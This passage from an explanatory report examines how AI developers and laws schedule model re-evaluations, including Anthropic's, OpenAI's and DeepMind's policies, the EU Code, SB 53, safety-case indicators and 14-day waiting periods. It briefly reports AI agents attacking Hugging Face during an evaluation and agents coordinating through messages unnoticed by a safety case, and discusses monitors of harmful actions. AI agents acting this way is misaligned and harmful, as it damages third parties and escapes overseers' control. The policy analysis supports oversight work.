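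A daily forecast will also vary for reasons unrelated to real events. On the respiratory question, one AI forecaster gave Alexander 7% and a second gave him 8.8%, so a move of two points probably shouldn't trigger a re-evaluation. A forecaster's developer may change the underlying model, which could shift all its predictions at once. A user can check for this by rerunning a set of old questions with the same background material after each update.

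Judgments about AI often concern events unlike any in the forecasters' record, and Alexander doubts that AI forecasters' success on short-term questions carries over to long-term or very unusual ones. An AI forecaster that works from public sources also can't detect an unannounced change to a model unless someone has reported it. It can easily update a forecast when news about AI comes out, but someone still has to test the model.

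## Re-evaluation dates and triggers in company policies and laws

Several AI companies have published policies that commit them to re-evaluating their models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The most detailed schedule is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, an overall assessment of catastrophic risk, every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those models. The rule for internal models covers misalignment and automated research, but not chemical or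 biological weapons. Incidents don't trigger a new analysis, so if an accident showed that an assessment was wrong, under the policy Anthropic could wait until the next Risk Report to correct it. This version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assesses each frontier model it plans to release, and agents it uses only internally if they are a substantial advance. It reassesses an existing model if a change in how people can use it, such as letting customers fine-tune it, makes the old assessment inapplicable. The framework sets no interval in months between assessments. These rules may change soon, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model neared a critical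 threshold for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets no fixed interval for re-evaluation either. Throughout a model's development and use, the company tests it for capabilities that could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company does another risk assessment if the model gains important new capabilities or improves materially.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. They send the AI Office an updated report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed or another exception applies. They must update the report sooner if something seriously weakens the case that the model's risk is acceptable. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing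 power per answer, new uses, serious incidents and evidence that the original tests were unreliable. These cover nearly every kind of change that can make a capability estimate wrong. Developers who deliberately make such a change must finish the new assessment before releasing it.

California's SB 53 puts its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers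 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days for most incidents.

| Rules | Interval | Triggers | Internal use | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3–6 months | Significantly more capable public model; significantly riskier internal model | Yes, for misalignment and automated research | The public, with redactions; at least 200 employees see everything |
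| OpenAI | None | New frontier model; large capability gain; changed conditions of use | Yes, for agents that are a substantial advance | Internal safety group, leadership and board; summaries for the public |
| Google DeepMind | None in months | Important new capability or material improvement | Yes, for some large-scale uses | Internal committees; summaries for the public |
| EU Code | 6 months, with exceptions | Material change in the model, its tools or its use; serious incident; unreliable tests | Lighter tests during development | AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public |
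| SB 53 | 3 months for internal use; yearly for the framework | New or substantially modified model | Yes | State emergency office; reports for the public |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | State office; reports for the public |

SB 53 requires developers to write and follow their own framework, and they decide which modifications are substantial. The law mostly doesn't specify when they must test, so if a company's policy leaves something out, the law may not require it of that company either.

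Outsiders also see the evidence late. Anthropic's report can describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the company asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report. It must arrange an outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. METR's first review of the August report came out 14 weeks after the period it covered.

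Assessors who work inside a company could shorten this delay. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November with four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research.

### From compute multiples to judgment

The early policies relied more on numerical triggers. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts both training compute and improvements in algorithms. It also called for tests after every three months of post-training improvements. OpenAI (2023) chose a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

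These multiples imply different schedules. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a twofold increase takes about 4 months, a fourfold increase about 8, and a sixfold increase about 10.

Anthropic's original rule also required testers to leave a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between the level at which their tests raised an alarm and the level that would be dangerous. If compute grew fourfold before the next test, a factor of 1.5 would be left for errors. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of changes to the policy that its evaluations in one field were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence.

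In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement and extended the three-month limit to six months. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy and replaced the compute trigger with Risk Reports and judgments about whether a model is "significantly" more capable or risky.

Anthropic had already begun to rely on comparisons between models. It was increasingly hard to rule out that a new model had crossed the company's threshold for automated research, and the assessments had become more subjective than Anthropic wanted. So when it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Deciding whether a model is clearly better than its predecessor is usually easier than deciding whether it has crossed a loosely defined threshold.

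Rules based on judgment can cover a scaffold or a new use, which a count of training compute can't, but they are much harder to enforce. An outsider with the training records could check whether compute had quadrupled, but two honest experts can disagree about whether an improvement is significant. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes the related criticism that the company's framework relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

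The definitions also go out of date. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Two rules and the margin calculation

If a developer re-evaluates its models every six months while capability doubles every four, capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.8, between evaluations. A system with a twofold margin would use it up two months before the next evaluation. Anthropic's reports can also be a month out of date when published. Just before a new report, the previous one may therefore describe the situation seven months earlier, and capability may have grown by a factor of 3.4 since then.

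Six months between evaluations was safer when Anthropic chose that interval, because capability was then doubling every seven months and grew by a factor of 1.8 in six. When capability doubles every four months, evaluations would have to be about three and a half months apart to keep growth between them that low. Anthropic's current range of three to six months includes that interval but also allows longer ones.

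The triggers for early updates close much of this gap. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February rewrite, raises the concern that a report every three to six months doesn't match the timing of model releases, but finds the extra analyses largely reassuring. If a public release more than doubled the best time horizon, as Opus 4.6 did, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis when it released the model. For an internal model, the 30 days begin when the company decides that the risks are significantly greater, which could be well after its staff start using the model.

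A rule based only on training compute doesn't require a test when a developer adds a new scaffold to a model, because adding one takes no training. In the earlier example, a system with a twofold margin would have reached the danger level in four months, but a scaffold that made it 1.5 times as capable cut that to 1.7 months. If the next large training run finishes a year after the scaffold is added, the system could spend about ten months past the danger level before the rule requires a test.

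In the review described earlier, Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. A single technique could therefore improve a model more than the fourfold compute increase that set off Anthropic's old trigger, without setting it off. Anthropic's rule also had a time limit for post-training improvements, so the company should still have caught the change, but up to six months late.

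| Change | Six-month interval alone | Fourfold-compute trigger alone |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger training run | Up to six months late | Caught |
| Several small training updates | Up to six months late | Caught once they add up to fourfold |
| Better scaffold or larger token budget | Up to six months late | Missed |
| Many copies that can communicate | Up to six months late, if evaluators test groups | Missed |
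| Safeguard that stops working | Up to six months late, if evaluators check safeguards | Missed |

The last two changes could also fail to set off Anthropic's triggers, which mostly concern new models. If the company gave an existing model new permissions or ran a thousand more copies of it, someone would have to argue that the same model was now significantly riskier. The EU Code covers such changes more directly, since it treats a material change in a model's tools or use as a reason in itself to update the report.

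### Whether frequent tests crowd out better ones

Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations in 2024, partly because of the demands on its staff. The three-month schedule had made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. One set of evaluations finished three days late, and Anthropic thought the extra time had improved them. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers.

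This is a serious objection, since a rushed test can be wrong from the first day, and repeating it every three months won't fix it. But whether frequent rushed tests are better than less frequent careful ones depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose a rushed test underestimates capability by a factor of 1.5 and a careful one by a factor of 1.1, and a developer can run either rushed tests every three months or careful ones every six. The table shows how far actual capability could exceed the latest estimate just before the next test.

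| Doubling time | Rushed tests every 3 months | Careful tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |

With these figures, Anthropic's choice made no difference to the worst case at the older pace, and the company learned more from the careful tests. At a doubling every four months, the longer interval is worse. But nobody has published how large the errors in rushed tests are. If rushed tests underestimated capability by a factor of 2, the careful tests would be slightly better even at that pace.

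Developers can also split the work, as Anthropic now does by publishing a shorter analysis with important releases and keeping its most thorough work for the Risk Reports. It still had to relax the schedule again in July 2026, allowing a report's coverage to end 30 days before publication so that staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice.

### Safety cases that are kept up to date

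A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but calls that an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

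This requirement would apply earlier than most current rules, which cover models that people are about to use. Models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore describes separate precautions for research, internal use and public release.

An ordinary safety case describes a system at the time of approval. To keep the case current, a developer can attach a measurable indicator to each claim and set a limit for it. When an indicator passes its limit, the claim and every conclusion that depends on it lose their support until someone has investigated. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, recommends such indicators.

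Suppose a company argues that its coding agent is safe because it can't reach the internet and because a monitor catches at least 95% of harmful actions. To check the first claim, the company can count connections out of the agent's sandbox, with a limit of zero. To check the second, it can plant 100 simulated harmful actions a week and raise an alarm if the monitor catches fewer than 95. If the monitor's true detection rate fell from 97% to 90%, there would be a 94% chance of an alarm in the first week. But even at 97%, chance alone would trigger an alarm in about 8% of weeks, or about four times a year.

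An alarm also shows which part of the argument has failed. If the monitor is the only part that has become worse, the company can repair it without repeating every capability test, which partly answers the objection about staff time. However, Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

Indicators also cover only the claims that somebody wrote down. The developers of the July evaluation expected each agent to work alone. A safety case that relied on this unstated assumption, with no indicator for messages between agents, would have shown nothing wrong while the agents organized the attack.

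In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Decisions would therefore depend on unprincipled judgments, and companies under pressure to continue would probably get approval. Westover also thinks that blocking only dangerous deployments may slow progress too late.

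This is a strong argument against using safety cases to decide how fast AI development should go, but a weaker one against using them to decide what to re-evaluate. Even a safety case that convinces no one that a model is safe can list the tests, tools and safeguards behind the company's judgment, and monitoring can show when one of them changes.

### Fourteen days before a new model does research

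In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described steps the company was taking on its own. In one of these, a trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future AI models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. He would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

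The main purpose of the wait is to slow the cycle in which AI models help build better ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that 14-day waits throughout a period of very fast progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

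Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models led to a loss of control, the waits would total only 84 days.

The wait could also give evaluators time to find problems before a model starts to shape its successors. Two weeks is about long enough for one round of METR's capability tests and some tests of behavior. Running many copies at once helps find rare problems. If a model does something dangerous on average once in 1,000 days of operation, there is a 75% chance that evaluators running 100 copies for two weeks would see it at least once.

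Testing more copies of an agent doesn't help find problems that take a long time to develop. If an agent starts to misbehave only after building up three weeks of memories, a two-week test will miss it however many agents take part. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes this point about long tasks, memory and large groups of agents, and suggests that waiting periods should become longer as models become more capable. Large groups may be easier to test in two weeks than long tasks or memory, because the July events that Greenblatt and his colleagues investigated took only a week. But an evaluator would have to run several large groups on purpose.

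Two weeks also leave little time to act on what the tests find. If evaluators discover a serious fault on the twelfth day, the company can't retrain the model and repeat the tests before the wait ends. As Amodei words the commitment, the restriction expires after 14 days whatever the tests show, although Anthropic could extend it. Annawang points out that a wait could instead last until the developer has met some condition.

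Evaluators can gain time by testing checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. In annawang's proposal, the developer gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, which starts the waiting period and later lets the auditor confirm that the deployed version is the one the evaluators tested. The finished model may behave differently from a checkpoint saved before the last round of post-training, so it would need its own fingerprint and a new waiting period.
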